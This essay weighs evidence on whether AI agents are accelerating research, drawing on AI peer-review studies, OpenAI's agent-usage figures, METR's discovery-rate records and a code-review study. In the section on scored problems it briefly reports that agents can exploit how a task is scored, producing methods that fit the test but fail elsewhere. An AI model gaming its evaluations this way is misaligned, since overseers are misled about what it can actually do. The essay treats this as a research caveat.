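*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, as assessed by 45 scientists. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel commented on, but made only 46% of the panel's specific criticisms. Of the points that only the AI reviewers raised, 82% were correct. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two people. A fifth AI reviewer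 would therefore often repeat the first four, and the same problem of shared judgement limits a population of identical copies.

At the 2026 conference of AAAI, a large AI association, organisers added AI reviews to the human ones. In a survey described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but 49% thought the reviews missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

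Machines can therefore already supply much of the criticism an author needs. Choosing what to research is harder because it requires ranking ideas before anyone has tested them, and neither study examined that.

### Where OpenAI's researchers step in

Researchers at AI companies rarely leave an agent to work on a question alone for six days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at customer prices.

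OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, including on harder tasks. But people still had to step in during more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. An intervention might be a one-line correction or a change of plan, and only a change of plan would show that the agent lacked a researcher's judgement.

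The company also sorted agents' output using Epoch AI's list of six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Work in every phase grew between January and August. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and technical help and experiment monitoring have grown considerably since then. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output. According to OpenAI, people still judge which ideas and results to pursue and decide whether to expand or stop a project.

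This resembles the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents were strong at building and running but weak at deciding. But a small share of output does not prove that agents plan badly, because a plan takes fewer words than a program and researchers may prefer to make the interesting decisions themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that the automated researcher OpenAI plans to build next would set its own research questions. OpenAI would then have to hand over the phase of research with the least evidence that agents can work alone.

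### Problems with a score

Agents do much better when a research problem comes with a score. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples, including a 2026 Anthropic project in which agents worked in parallel as automated researchers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. They looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising a machine more capable than themselves. A program scored each method by how well the trained model performed, and Anthropic reported that the agents did better than people in a limited comparison.

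Agents can also exploit the way a problem is scored. A method can score well because it suits the particular models and data in the test, then fail elsewhere, so success on a scorable problem is only partial evidence that an agent can do alignment research.

If agents are good at scorable problems, public records of discoveries should show it. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for changes in the rate of discovery in three fields.

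| Public record | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws disclosed in cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| Security flaws disclosed in OpenSSL, encryption software | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws disclosed in the Firefox browser | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| New combinatorics papers posted online per month | 368 on average | 743 in July |
| Yearly gain of the chess program Stockfish, in rating points | About 50 | No sign of acceleration |

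Disclosures of security flaws have accelerated. According to one database that METR cites, known flaws grew by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew by 10%. Exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure, so that delay may partly explain the gap.

METR found some acceleration in mathematics but thought it hard to measure. In 2026, AI helped to resolve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, which a counterexample disproved in three or more dimensions. The number of combinatorics papers in an online archive doubled, but this is weaker evidence of acceleration. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found that the number of papers in the archive had risen, but that each paper had no more results and errors in mathematical theorems had not fallen.

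The third field, optimisation, matters most to recursive self-improvement because it includes making AI training cheaper. METR collected seven records of progress on problems such as compressing text, multiplying matrices and training small models quickly, and none showed a clear acceleration. In one contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time, five AI contributions account for a fairly small share of a roughly 700-fold improvement since 2019.

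Computers can easily check all these optimisation results, but automatic checking is evidently not enough to make discovery accelerate. METR suggests several explanations, including differences in how much people have spent on agents, how well the problems suit language models, and how much companies disclose. Secrecy is a plausible explanation for AI training. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had launched and monitored a training process whose results made its models produce text more than 15% more efficiently. Secrecy can't explain Stockfish, whose code is public, but lack of effort can, since only one accepted change credits a language model. There may also be fewer easy improvements left in a contest that experts have worked on for years than in software that nobody has searched thoroughly for flaws.

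### Code review at one company

Work finished at one step of a process can pile up at the next. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed.

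Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Little changed when the company announced the target. Developers produced about 12% more when they began to use AI, and their output kept growing as they gained experience. The researchers' preferred estimate, which removes company-wide trends, is a gain of 1.46 times. The rise does not seem to come from splitting work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request nearly doubled in length.

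Normally a colleague reads each change before it enters the code. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. This is the new bottleneck one would expect from Chollet's factory line. The company relieved it by giving much of the work to software. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became thinner, as the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%.

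The switch took months, which is useful evidence on how long workarounds take. It does not seem to have caused a sudden fall in quality, since the company accepted about the same share of changes as before and did not undo a larger share of them. But those measures can miss later defects and code that is hard to maintain. He and colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools. They also found a large gain in code repositories created since 2022 but only a small, statistically uncertain one in older repositories, where much of the relevant knowledge may be in the heads of long-serving staff. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, which may explain the difference instead.

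A research laboratory would find this workaround harder to copy. Tests or users often expose bad code within weeks of a reviewer approving it, but a laboratory that approves a bad research direction may learn of the mistake only after a year of work.

### A limit in the environment or in the models

One reading of this evidence is that research agents have run into the limits the situated view predicts. They do well when a computer can supply the whole environment and judge the results, but struggle when other people have to judge them. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. If those tasks need judgement that researchers acquire only by working in a community for years, better models will not remove the bottleneck quickly.

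The other reading is that the gaps are closing at a measurable rate. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators before revealing any results, and nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents fixed every error but one. As recently as April 2025, Patel said that, as far as he knew, language models had not made a single new discovery. Time horizons have been doubling about every four months, and Epoch AI lists them among the measures with strong evidence of acceleration.

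The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues fits poorly with the first reading, because the agents left time, computing power and criticism unused. They were limited by their own abilities rather than their surroundings, since they lacked a sense of when a small test is too weak to settle a question and when an idea deserves another attempt. A defender of the situated view can answer that people learn this sense from supervisors and colleagues, and that little of it is written down. That may be true, but then the obstacle is a shortage of suitable training, which a developer could reduce by recording how experienced researchers make such decisions.

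Repeating the experiment with more papers could distinguish between these readings. Suppose the researchers behind 30 unpublished papers each gave their question to an older model, to a newer one, and to the older model with an hour of their own advice on the second and fourth days. If the newer model did much better than the older one when neither had advice, better models alone would be closing the gap. If advice helped the older model far more than switching to the newer one did, people would still be contributing something that progress in AI had not replaced. Kirgis and colleagues already plan to test newer models on a larger set of papers, so they would only need to add the advice.

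OpenAI could test this more easily with records it already keeps. If time horizons double every 129 days, they grow eightfold in about 13 months. If researchers' interventions followed the same trend, then by the second half of 2027 they would intervene in 32- to 64-hour tasks about as often as they did in four- to eight-hour tasks in the first half of 2026. If they still had to intervene in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks by then, better models would have done little to replace what people contribute. The company would need to report coding separately from the choice of experiments, because the situated view predicts that interventions will become rare in coding but stay common in choosing what to test.
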